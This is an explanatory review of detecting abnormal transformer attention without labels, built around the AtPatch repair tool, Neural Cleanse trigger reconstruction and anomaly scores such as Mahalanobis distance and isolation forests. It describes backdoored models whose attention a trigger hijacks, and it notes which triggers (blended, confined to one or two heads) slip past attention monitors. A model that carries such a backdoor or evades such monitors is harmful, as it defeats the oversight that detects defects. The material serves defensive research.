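# Detecting abnormal attention without labelled defects: false positives and the cost of unnecessary fixes

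## Attention maps, model defects and detection without labels

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in a text, patches in an image) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between the tokens, using numerical weights that set how much each token contributes to every other. Engineers can read these weights while the model runs.

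Some defects change the attention weights, so a program that monitors those weights might find a defect before it does harm. Engineers usually train such a detector on examples labelled healthy or defective. Those labels go out of date when the model or the defect changes, and no labels exist for unknown defects. A label-free detector learns what attention ordinarily looks like and flags departures from it. Some departures are harmless, so an engineer who alters the model at every flag will sometimes alter a model that was working.

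### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard form of attention. The network holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, the token's query, key and value. Loosely, the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for the information it offers, and the value for the content it passes on.

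To update one token, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with every key (multiply matching entries, then add). It divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key vector. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

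$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The attention map is the softmax part, before the multiplication by V.

Take the three-token text "not very good", with invented queries and keys of length 4:

| Token | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| not | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| very | (1, 2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| good | (2, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |

The query for "good" has dot products of 4, 2 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 1 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 12.83, so the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The same steps for the other two tokens complete the map:

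| Token being updated | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **not** | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| **very** | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| **good** | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Each row of the map shows the weights used to update one token. The update for "good" takes 58% of its weight from "not", which is sensible in a model that has to tell praise from complaint. Each column shows how much one token contributes to all the updates. The "good" column averages a little under one half, compared with one third if the weight were split evenly among the three tokens. Over-attention is abnormally high weight on particular tokens that leads the model to a wrong or biased output, and it appears in the map as a column whose weights are too high.

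Models that generate text one token at a time mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no prediction can depend on them. In the example, the "not" row becomes (1, 0, 0), the "very" row becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the "good" row stays the same. The first column now averages 0.69, twice its earlier average, although the queries and keys haven't changed. The mask alone can make a column heavy, and attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of weight regardless of their meaning, often add to the effect in healthy models.

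Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The original transformer's encoder, the half that reads the input, had 6 layers of 8 heads, so it produced 48 maps for a single input. Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads clearly learn different tasks, many of them apparently related to syntax or meaning. A map that is normal for one head may therefore be abnormal for another.

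### Three sources of abnormal attention

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. *AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for repairing attention while a model runs. The researchers planted a backdoor in an image transformer for handwritten digits and took 100 inputs on which the attack succeeded. The columns of the trigger tokens had an average attention weight of 0.71. When the researchers set those columns to zero, only 3 of the 100 attacks still worked, compared with an average of 99.3 when they zeroed the other columns one at a time. The zeroing matters more than the 0.71 because it shows that the attack depended on those columns, though only for one model on one easy dataset.

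Reliance on a protected attribute is harder to see. A model that makes predictions from personal records may rely on sex, race or age, and the standard check is to change only that field and see whether the prediction changes. On a census dataset, Weng and colleagues found that changing age alone altered 19.04% of the model's predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States, changing gender altered 12.49%. They then marked the changed fields' columns in the attention map as anomalous. That is a reasonable guess about where the bias is, but the test compares only predictions, so its result would be the same whatever the attention map looked like.

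Ordinary coding errors can distort attention too. If a programmer forgets to divide by √d_k, the weight on "not" in the last row of the example rises from 0.58 to 0.79. The effect is larger in a real model. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so scores spread out as the vectors gain entries. Vaswani and colleagues used d_k = 64 and introduced the scaling because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where it has almost no gradient to learn from.

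Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, found this error among 555 real faults collected from 96 software projects, and noted that it can be mistaken for overfitting. Another error on their list is applying the mask after the softmax. The "not" row of the example would then keep only its 0.24 and no longer sum to 1. They also describe a fault in the language model BERT. With one combination of settings, the code reused stored keys and values but did not update the relative positions of new tokens, so the model computed wrong attention weights without raising an error or warning.

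Many such faults need no attention monitor because they have explicit symptoms, such as a crash. This was true of 63.8% of the 292 faults that Jahan and colleagues classed as specific to attention. Another 21.9% were what they call silent, meaning that only inspection of the outputs reveals them, and 14.2% were latent, surfacing after long operation or in rare conditions. A monitor could help detect these last two groups, which make up roughly a third of the faults. Some faults concentrate attention weight on a few tokens and others spread it almost evenly, so a detector built only to find heavy columns in the attention map would miss the even spread.

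### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each case a score and flag the cases whose score passes a threshold. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 inputs whose true status is known, 100 of them defective (the numbers are again invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Healthy** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

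Recall is the share of defective cases that the detector flags, here 90/100 or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags, 45/900 or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are defective, 90/135 or 67%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are defective, 100/1,000 or 10%. Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same.

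All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective input scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two defective inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the defective input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how many false alarms an engineer will get at the threshold in use.

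An error rate also depends on whether a case is a column, a map, an input or a whole model, so a rate for one cannot simply be used for another.

### What "unsupervised" can mean

A supervised detector needs both healthy and defective examples, labelled as such. A clean-reference detector needs only data that someone has reason to believe is healthy. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes this setup for a neural network of unknown history. The defender has the trained network and a trusted set of samples on which it behaves normally, and must determine whether each new output comes from the same mechanisms that operate on those samples. A fully unlabelled detector has no trusted set, so it relies on any defects in its data being few and unlike the rest.

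A clean reference is harder to get for some defects than for others. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it still produces healthy maps on clean inputs. Leaving out the division by √d_k corrupts the map of every input, so the developer needs reference maps from an earlier version or a separate implementation.

Researchers apply "unsupervised" inconsistently to the two label-free arrangements. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, reserve it for methods that score a dataset from its own structure, and call training on clean data "semi-supervised". They point to an earlier study that claimed to test unsupervised methods but, by their definition, did not. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, find that use of "semi-supervised"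 confusing and keep the term for data in which some normal and some anomalous examples are labelled. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar data, uses "unsupervised" both for training sets that are all normal and for those polluted with anomalies. Some detectors combine the two arrangements. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compares detectors fitted only to trusted data with detectors that also see the unlabelled test data.

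Ruff and colleagues have an argument for treating the two label-free arrangements as one. Data that are certainly clean are rare, they say, so in practice both come down to assuming that most of the data are normal. They write the distribution of the collected data as

$$P=(1-\eta)P^{+}+\eta P^{-}$$

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contamination rate. A clean reference is the case η = 0. The same algorithm can run on either kind of data, so as a point about modelling this seems right.

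*Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany, 2026) reports tests of one method on a standard collection of 57 datasets, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The method averaged 0.627 with clean training data and 0.188 with contaminated data. Filtering out suspicious points during training raised the second figure to 0.343. This measure depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test data, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 0.627 is not evidence of how well a detector works without clean training data.

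Contamination in the training data tends to cause misses first. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of time-series data, describes how a detector that trains on hidden anomalies goes on to accept similar ones as normal. The builder can respond by tightening the definition of normal, but this produces more false alarms. In the scheme that Ruff and colleagues describe, the builder picks a level α and the detector flags the least probable share α of the data. If all the data are healthy, α is the false-positive rate the builder has accepted. If a share η is defective, α has to be at least η to catch all of it. The builder seldom knows η, and setting α high to guard against contamination produces more false alarms.

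Some studies of contamination still use clean data at one stage. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) corrupts the training data of eleven detectors but sets their thresholds on clean validation data, which an engineer with no trusted data could not do. Even a detector built without labels needs them for evaluation, because recall and the false-positive rate both require knowing which cases were defective.

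### Unusual attention and defective behaviour

None of these label-free methods starts from a definition of harm. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as any observation in a region where the distribution of normal data has low density. Among pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly in the everyday sense, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. Their review treats all three alike because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. It also mentions cancer patients with very long survival times, who are anomalous in the data and are the cases a researcher would most like to find.

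The same holds for attention. A map can be usual or unusual, and the model's behaviour can be healthy or defective, which allows four combinations:

| | Healthy behaviour | Defective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual attention** | Ordinary operation, no flag | A defect that leaves attention looking normal: a miss |
| **Unusual attention** | A rare but legitimate input, or a harmless habit of the model: a false alarm | A trigger that captures most of the weight: a correct detection |

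The averages given earlier show that attention weights alone may be weak evidence of a defect. The mask gave the first token of a harmless text a column average of 0.69, and the trigger tokens in the digit model averaged 0.71. A detector could not separate the two cases from these averages alone, but it could if it also knew which positions normally receive high weights in each model.

Cleaning the reference data does not remove the difficulty. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) delete suspicious points before training and report an average gain of 11.2% in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) across 8 models and 10 datasets. They assume that anomalies in the training data are harmful noise, but acknowledge that rare cases are sometimes informative. Applied to attention maps, the same step could delete rare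 healthy maps from the reference, and the detector would then flag similar healthy maps.

A detector can identify unusual attention, but an engineer debugging a model needs to know whether the model's behaviour is defective. Weng and colleagues connected the two by zeroing columns and counting the attacks that survived, but they already knew which inputs were attacks. Without that knowledge, the engineer must decide whether to act on a flag. Whether acting is the right choice depends on whether label-free detectors can find real defects, how often they are wrong, and what is lost by acting on a false alarm.

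## AtPatch: a detector trained on labelled defects, and the proposal to drop the labels

AtPatch, published by Weng and colleagues at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, automates the decision whether to act on a flag. While a model runs, the tool examines its attention maps and either leaves them alone or patches them. A patch changes the attention but not the model's weights. The detector learns from labelled defects, so its error rates are a baseline for detectors that don't use labels.

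### Making labelled examples

A developer who fears a backdoor usually has no example of it, because the attacker keeps the trigger secret. Weng and colleagues therefore generate examples with a search that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019).

An image model with a typical backdoor assigns every image that carries the trigger to one class, the target class. For a suspected target class *c*, the search looks for the smallest alteration that sends clean images to that class. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ of pixel colours and a mask *M*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying the trigger to an image *x* gives

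$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\Delta$$

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1, and the image stays as it was where the mask is 0. The search then solves

$$\min_{M,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(y_c,f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1$$

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's prediction, and the loss 𝓛 shrinks as the model becomes more confident that the altered image belongs to class *c*. The last term adds up the mask, so a larger λ favours a smaller trigger.

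In a healthy model, it takes a large alteration to push every image into one class, but a backdoor makes a small alteration sufficient. Wang and colleagues run the search once for each class and look for a class whose trigger is abnormally small. To score each trigger, they measure how far its size is from the median size, then divide by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. They flag a class as infected if its trigger is smaller than the median and scores above 2. For example, if five classes had triggers of size 20, 90, 95, 100 and 110, the median would be 95 and the median distance 5, so the smallest trigger would score about 10.

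This test is also a label-free detector, although it examines whole models and their classes instead of attention maps. It requires clean images and assumes that most classes are uninfected, but it needs no example of a backdoored model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their healthy counterparts scored below 2. The test was less reliable at identifying the infected class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the one infected class and 23 healthy ones. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless in practice, because the flagged classes are easier to attack and repairing them does not reduce the model's performance. The consequence could be worse for AtPatch, because if a developer took one of those 23 classes as the suspected target, the detector would train on a trigger that no attacker had planted.

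AtPatch pairs each clean image with a copy that carries the reconstructed trigger. It labels the columns of the tokens under the mask as anomalous, so the reconstructed trigger has to be in the right place. Wang and colleagues planted a white square in four models, and the search found it at the correct location each time. In two other models, whose triggers an attacker had optimised to excite particular neurons, the reconstructed trigger was much smaller than the original and appeared elsewhere in the image. Those models were convolutional networks, an older design, so the mismatch may not occur in transformers. Weng and colleagues give the detector's errors for only one test of an optimised trigger, in which it found the correct columns in 99.9% of the affected maps.

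Bias requires no search, because the developer chooses the protected attributes in advance. Weng and colleagues swap the attribute and use the records whose prediction changes as the defective examples, labelling the attribute's column as anomalous. They match each of these with a healthy record, one whose prediction does not change under such swaps. The healthy record has the same value of the protected attribute and differs in as few other fields as possible. Close matching helps the detector learn the effect of the attribute instead of an unrelated difference between two people.

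All these labels are synthetic, so a developer can build the detector without a real example of the defect but must still guess its type. The backdoor search assumes a fixed pattern that forces one class, and the bias procedure assumes a list of attributes. Neither would produce an example of attention computed without dividing by √d_k.

Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, describe a fault that is even further outside what AtPatch can detect. In a software library for image generation, a function merged the query, key and value matrices into one but left the old matrices in place. Later fine-tuning updated the old matrices, which no longer affected the output. The run finished without errors and the training loss fell, but the model's behaviour did not change. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues say that AtPatch targets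 a narrow failure mode. They are presenting a rival tool, but the way AtPatch obtains its labels supports their judgement.

### From attention maps to flagged columns

AtPatch first averages the maps of all the heads in a layer into a single map. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over the map to pick up local patterns, extracts features from it. A multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, then converts the features into a probability that each column is anomalous.

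Weng and colleagues train the detector with two equally weighted losses. A cross-entropy loss penalises it for giving a low probability to an anomalous column or a high one to a normal column. A contrastive loss pushes the features of normal and anomalous columns apart. They compare the procedure to delta debugging, in which a programmer narrows down the difference between a run that passes and a run that fails.

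Averaging over heads makes the detector simpler but discards information. Suppose that a layer has twelve heads and each gives a certain token a weight of 0.05. If a trigger raises the weight to 0.9 in one head, the average becomes

$$\frac{0.9+11\times0.05}{12}\approx0.12$$

The detector receives the same 0.12 when all twelve heads give the token a weight of 0.12, which may be ordinary. It could still flag the column if healthy maps rarely reach 0.12, but it does not receive the 0.9 that would have made the case obvious.

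Some backdoors seem to behave this way. *TCAP* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, found that very few heads showed the trigger's effect on attention. Its method examines the heads separately and uses those that respond to the trigger. Averaging left enough signal for AtPatch to work on the models that Weng and colleagues tested, but a backdoor confined to one or two heads would be harder to detect.

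AtPatch flags a column when its estimated probability of being defective exceeds 0.1. This threshold is low enough that, if the probabilities are accurate, the tool will alter a column that has an 89% chance of being healthy. Weng and colleagues chose the value on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and kept it for the other datasets. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more missed defects.

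### How the patch works

Once AtPatch has flagged a column, it replaces the weights with benign ones. These are averages over the clean examples in the training data, with separate values for each layer and column. It then rescales the other columns so that every row still sums to 1. If a row has weights *a* and the detector has flagged column *k*, for which the benign value is *q*, the new weights *b* are

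$$b_k=q,\qquad b_j=a_j\,\frac{1-q}{1-a_k}\quad\text{for } j\neq k$$

If the detector flags the first column of the row (0.71, 0.20, 0.09) and the benign value is 0.30, AtPatch replaces 0.71 with 0.30. The other two weights summed to 0.29 and must now sum to 0.70, so AtPatch multiplies each by 0.70/0.29, or about 2.41. The new row is (0.30, 0.48, 0.22). The second token still has a little over twice the weight of the third.

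Without the rescaling, the row would be (0.30, 0.20, 0.09). The weights used to compute the output would add up to only 0.59, and the first token would still have about half of that total. Weng and colleagues tested the patch without rescaling on a backdoored model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The attack succeeded 22.37% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the full patch. On the census data, changing a person's age altered 9.31% of predictions without rescaling and 0.11% with it.

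The earlier test on the digit model gives reason to expect that changing a few columns will stop an attack. Zeroing the trigger's columns stopped 97 of 100 attacks, while zeroing other columns stopped almost none. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Weng and colleagues zeroed the trigger's columns together and the others one at a time, but that does not easily explain such a large gap. The patch is also gentler than zeroing, since it leaves the token with a normal amount of weight instead of none.

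### Effect on attacks and accuracy

Weng and colleagues tested AtPatch on nine backdoored image models, covering three datasets and three kinds of attack. In a BadNets attack, the attacker stamps a fixed pattern on some training images and trains the model from scratch. In a Trojan attack, the attacker computes a noise pattern suited to the model, then fine-tunes the model to respond to it. A Hidden attack uses a faint, semi-transparent pattern. The researchers adjusted every attack until it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

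They compared AtPatch with three methods that alter the model itself. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data and then retrains the model. CARE adjusts the weights of neurons that it identifies as causes of the defect, and IDNN isolates a small set of such neurons. The averages over the nine models were:

| Method | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
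| No repair | 98.83% | 88.92% |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.28% | 75.41% |
| CARE | 7.62% | 68.58% |
| IDNN | 9.50% | 73.14% |
| **AtPatch** | **0.46%** | **88.85%** |

AtPatch nearly eliminated the attacks and reduced accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, while the other methods reduced it by between 13 and 20 points. Their designers had mainly older kinds of neural network in mind, so the comparison probably overstates AtPatch's advantage. But AtPatch also has a structural advantage, because it changes the processing only of inputs it flags, while a method that edits the model's weights changes the processing of every input, including healthy ones.

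The results for bias were similar. Across seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the share of predictions that changed with the attribute fell from 9.93% to 0.04%, and accuracy fell from 79.20% to 79.17%. In a smaller test on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, attack success fell from 97.90% to 0.70%. Accuracy fell from 87.63% to 87.34%, a small loss, though larger than the average for images.

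In Weng and colleagues' tests of the tool's components, AtPatch flagged an average of one to three columns per map, so its success comes from defects that occupy few tokens. Some triggers cover the whole image. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a study of backdoors in image encoders, notes that detectors that look for concentrated attention struggle with these blended triggers. The trigger's features still dominate the model's attention, but they are spread over the image. A patch that replaced every column would also be a problem for AtPatch's formula, because it would leave none to rescale.

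### The detector's errors

Weng and colleagues measured the detector on six of their configurations, chosen because AtPatch had done slightly worse on them. For each, they combined defective test cases with an equal number of clean ones.

| Dataset and defect | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), Hidden attack | 0.994 | 0.020 | 0.981 |
| FASHION (clothing), Trojan attack | 0.999 | 0.059 | 0.945 |
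| CIFAR-10 (photographs), BadNets attack | 1.000 | 0.082 | 0.924 |
| Census, bias by age | 0.995 | 0.040 | 0.962 |
| COMPAS, bias by race | 1.000 | 0.099 | 0.910 |
| Bank marketing, bias by education | 1.000 | 0.051 | 0.952 |

The evaluation scores each attention map as a whole. A clean map counts as a false positive if the detector flags even one of its columns. A defective map counts as a correct detection only if the detector flags all the anomalous columns and no others. The recall is impressive given this strict standard. The precision figures are based on an equal mix of clean and defective cases, so precision would be lower in a system where most inputs are clean.

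The false-positive rate per map also understates how often AtPatch would alter the processing of a clean input, because the tool examines one averaged map per layer and applies a patch if it flags a column in any of them. In a six-layer model with independent false alarms, a rate of 0.020 per map would affect 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of clean inputs, and a rate of 0.099 would affect about 47%. False alarms in different layers probably tend to occur on the same inputs, which would lower these figures, but if every layer has the same rate, the figures can't fall below it.

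Accuracy did not fall despite the false positives. On COMPAS, where the detector flagged 9.9% of clean maps, accuracy went from 68.36% to 68.74% after Weng and colleagues applied AtPatch for bias by race. On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, where it flagged 8.2%, accuracy went from 81.74% to 81.92%. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the detector leaving most clean maps unchanged. That explains part of the result, but it is still surprising that changing about one clean map in ten did not lower accuracy.

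Another possible explanation is that many false positives were nearly harmless. The patch's replacement values are averages from healthy maps, so patching an ordinary column changes little. If a healthy row is (0.36, 0.44, 0.20) and the benign value for the first column is 0.30, the patched row is (0.30, 0.48, 0.22). No weight moves by more than 0.06, compared with 0.41 in the earlier example.

An unchanged average can also hide changes to individual predictions. If a patch corrects ten predictions and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same. Weng and colleagues measured accuracy over the whole clean test set, without separating the inputs AtPatch altered from those it left alone. Their result is therefore good evidence that false positives did little overall damage in these models, but weaker evidence that each needless patch was harmless.

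### Changes in the data and changes in the defect

Weng and colleagues distinguish new kinds of input from new patterns of over-attention. They expect AtPatch to cope with unfamiliar inputs because the detector works on attention maps, not images. To test this, they trained a detector on MNIST digits and used it on FASHION clothing images. Attack success was 1.13%, close to the original 0.90%.

This result is encouraging, but both datasets consist of small grey images in ten classes. Weng and colleagues also report only the attack success rate for the test, and a detector that flagged far too many clean maps could achieve the same rate. The experiment therefore shows that the detector still caught attacks on the new data, but not how many false alarms it raised.

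A new trigger or a different protected attribute is a harder case, because the labelled examples no longer match what the model does. Weng and colleagues advise developers to reconstruct the trigger and retrain the detector. In their experiments, making the pairs took about 13 seconds, collecting the attention maps took less than 30 seconds, and training took about a minute.

Computing time would rise with the number of classes a developer had to check. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for their face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes, although a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours. But computing time is a weak reason to give up labels for models as small as AtPatch's. The stronger reason is that a developer can't label a type of defect that nobody has thought of. Retraining the detector also helps only if someone realises it is out of date.

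### The proposal to drop the labels

Weng and colleagues suggest that future work replace the supervised detector with unsupervised anomaly detection, which would find over-attention without labelled examples. They say this could remove the need for retraining when the model changes, but that depends on the kind of detector. If an update changes a model's healthy maps, a developer with a clean-reference detector has to collect new ones and refit the detector. This would still be an improvement, because healthy maps are usually easier to obtain than defective ones.

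Weng and colleagues also warn that unsupervised methods are "known to suffer from high false positive rates", so a tool that relied on one might patch attention that needed no repair, or patch it wrongly. They call the balance between generalisation and precision an open challenge. The warning is plausible, since a detector without labels cannot learn which unusual attention maps are harmless. But Weng and colleagues cite no source for it and did not build an unsupervised detector to test it.

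AtPatch's false positives may have been harmless because many of the flagged maps were close to the healthy average, so replacing their columns with average values changed them little. A label-free detector flags maps that are far from what is usual, and the patch changes those maps most. If a healthy input needs a weight of 0.71 on its first token, for example, a false alarm would cut the weight to 0.30, just as it would for a trigger. The steady accuracy in AtPatch's tests may therefore not carry over to a label-free version, even one with the same false-positive rate of 2.0% to 9.9%.

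## How detectors score attention without labels, and the limits theory sets

A label-free replacement for AtPatch's detector would reduce each attention map to a few numbers, called features, and score how far they are from their usual values. Without labels, training cannot correct a poor choice of feature or score, and either mistake can cause missed defects and false alarms.

### From a map to features

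One possible feature is the largest column weight, which is the highest of the map's column averages. In the "not very good" example, it is 0.49, for "good". This feature rises when a trigger draws weight from the whole input. But it doesn't include position, so it can't be used to distinguish a trigger from a first token that harmlessly draws heavy weight.

Another is entropy, which measures how evenly a row spreads its weight. For a row with weights *a*, it is

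$$H=-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln *n* when *n* tokens share it equally. The row for "good" has an entropy of 0.97, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. If a programmer forgets to divide by √d_k, it falls to 0.67. Averaged over the rows, entropy can reveal concentrated attention even when each row concentrates on a different token and no column is heavy. It also rises when a fault spreads the weight too evenly. But the maximum entropy grows with the length of the input, from 2.30 for 10 tokens to 4.61 for 100. A detector fitted to long texts could flag short ones just because they are short, unless the engineer corrects for length.

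A detector can also measure the distance from an average healthy map, for example by adding up the absolute differences between column averages. Suppose that in an eleven-token input the healthy average is 0.30 for the first column and 0.07 for each of the others. A harmless map with 0.70 in the first column and 0.03 in each of the others is 0.80 away. A triggered map with 0.71 in the sixth column and 0.029 in each of the others is 1.28 away. Because the distance depends on where the weight falls, it separates these two maps even though their largest column weights are nearly equal. It works best when a position means the same thing in every input, as with the fields of a personal record, and less well in ordinary text, where the sixth token could be anything.

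### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score counts how many standard deviations each feature is from its healthy average. That treats the features as unrelated, although maps with a heavy column usually have low entropy. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the relationship. If *x* is the list of features for a new map, μ the healthy average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary separately and together, the squared distance is

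$$D^2=(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

In their survey *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) state the assumption behind statistical scores of this kind, which is that normal cases fall where a fitted probability model puts high probability and anomalies fall where it puts low. For the Mahalanobis distance, the model is a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud.

Here is an invented example. Healthy maps have an average largest column weight of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an average entropy of 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation ρ between the two features is −0.8. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the average, the formula becomes

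$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

A triggered map has a largest column weight of 0.71 and an entropy of 1.0, so *z*₁ = 4.1 and *z*₂ = −2.5. Its squared distance is (16.81 − 16.40 + 6.25)/0.36 = 18.5. A harmless map with a weight of 0.70 and the same entropy scores 17.4. If the healthy features are Gaussian, 99% of healthy maps score below 9.2. A detector with that cut-off flags both maps.

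The Gaussian model implies that only about one healthy map in 6,000 should score 17.4 or higher, but real attention may not follow that model. If 3% of harmless inputs put that much weight on their first token, the detector will flag at least 3% of healthy maps instead of the 1% the engineer intended.

The correlation between the two features can affect the score more than either feature does. A map with a weight of 0.50 and an entropy of 1.2 is two standard deviations from average on both, but it scores only 4.4 because heavy columns and low entropy usually occur together. A map with a weight of 0.20 and an entropy of 1.4 is closer to average on both, but it scores 15.7 because its rows are concentrated and yet no column is heavy. This happens when each token attends mainly to its neighbour, which can also be harmless.

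A detector for a whole model needs many more features. Two features for each of the 48 attention maps in the original transformer's encoder make 96, and their covariance matrix has 4,656 distinct entries to estimate. A small set of healthy maps would give poor estimates. For one of its scores, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* had too little data for the number of dimensions and had to project the data into a smaller space first.

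### Neighbours, random cuts and reconstruction

Healthy maps may form several clusters, perhaps one for short inputs and another for long ones, and a single cloud would fit them badly. The local outlier factor compares a map only with its *k* nearest neighbours, the set N_k(x):

$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)}$$

The local density lrd_k is 1 divided by the average distance from a map to its *k* nearest neighbours. (The full definition raises any distance shorter than the neighbour's own distance to its *k*th neighbour up to that value, so that very close pairs don't distort the result.) A healthy map is assumed to lie in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, which gives a score near 1. If the maps in a tight cluster are 0.02 apart, a new map 0.10 away from them scores about 5. The same gap would give a score of about 1 beside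 a loose cluster whose maps are 0.10 apart. In fully unlabelled data, many inputs with the same trigger could form their own cluster, where each would have close neighbours and look normal.

An isolation forest uses random cuts instead of distances. Each tree in the forest picks a feature and a cutting point at random, divides the maps into two groups, and repeats this until each map is alone. If E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts needed to isolate map *x*, the score is

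$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{i}-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where c(n) is the number of cuts to expect for an ordinary map among *n*. For 256 maps it is 10.2. A map that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76. The method assumes that anomalies are few and different enough for a few cuts to separate them. Since each cut uses one feature, a map whose features are unusual only in combination, like the one with a weight of 0.20 and an entropy of 1.4, is likely to take more cuts than an extreme one.

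Reconstruction methods train a model to compress healthy maps and rebuild them. The score is the error in the rebuilt version x̂:

$$E(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

These methods assume that a model fitted to healthy maps will reconstruct a defective one badly. The model can be a neural network, or it can keep only the main directions in which healthy maps vary. In the example, the main direction is the line along which column weight rises as entropy falls. If the detector keeps only that direction and measures the features in standard deviations, the reconstruction error is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/2, and 99% of healthy maps have an error below 1.33.

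| Invented map | Largest column weight | Entropy | Squared Mahalanobis distance (flag above 9.2) | Reconstruction error (flag above 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 0.71 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 1.28 |
| Harmless, heavy first token | 0.70 | 1.0 | 17.4 | 1.13 |
| Harmless, each token uses its neighbour | 0.20 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 3.13 |

The reconstruction detector flags a harmless map and misses the trigger. The trigger exaggerates a pattern that healthy maps already have, so the compressor reconstructs it fairly well.

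Different scores can perform similarly in practice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors that applied the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor to the same internal values did well and badly in largely the same cases, with a correlation of 0.97. An engineer with too many false alarms may therefore gain more from better features than from a different score.

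### Where the false-alarm claim comes from

Weng and colleagues warned that unsupervised methods have high false-positive rates but gave no source. Chandola and colleagues make a similar but conditional claim in their survey. They write that methods needing no training data assume normal cases are far more frequent than anomalies in the test data, and that these methods have a high false-alarm rate when the assumption is false. They infer this from the assumption and give no measured rate.

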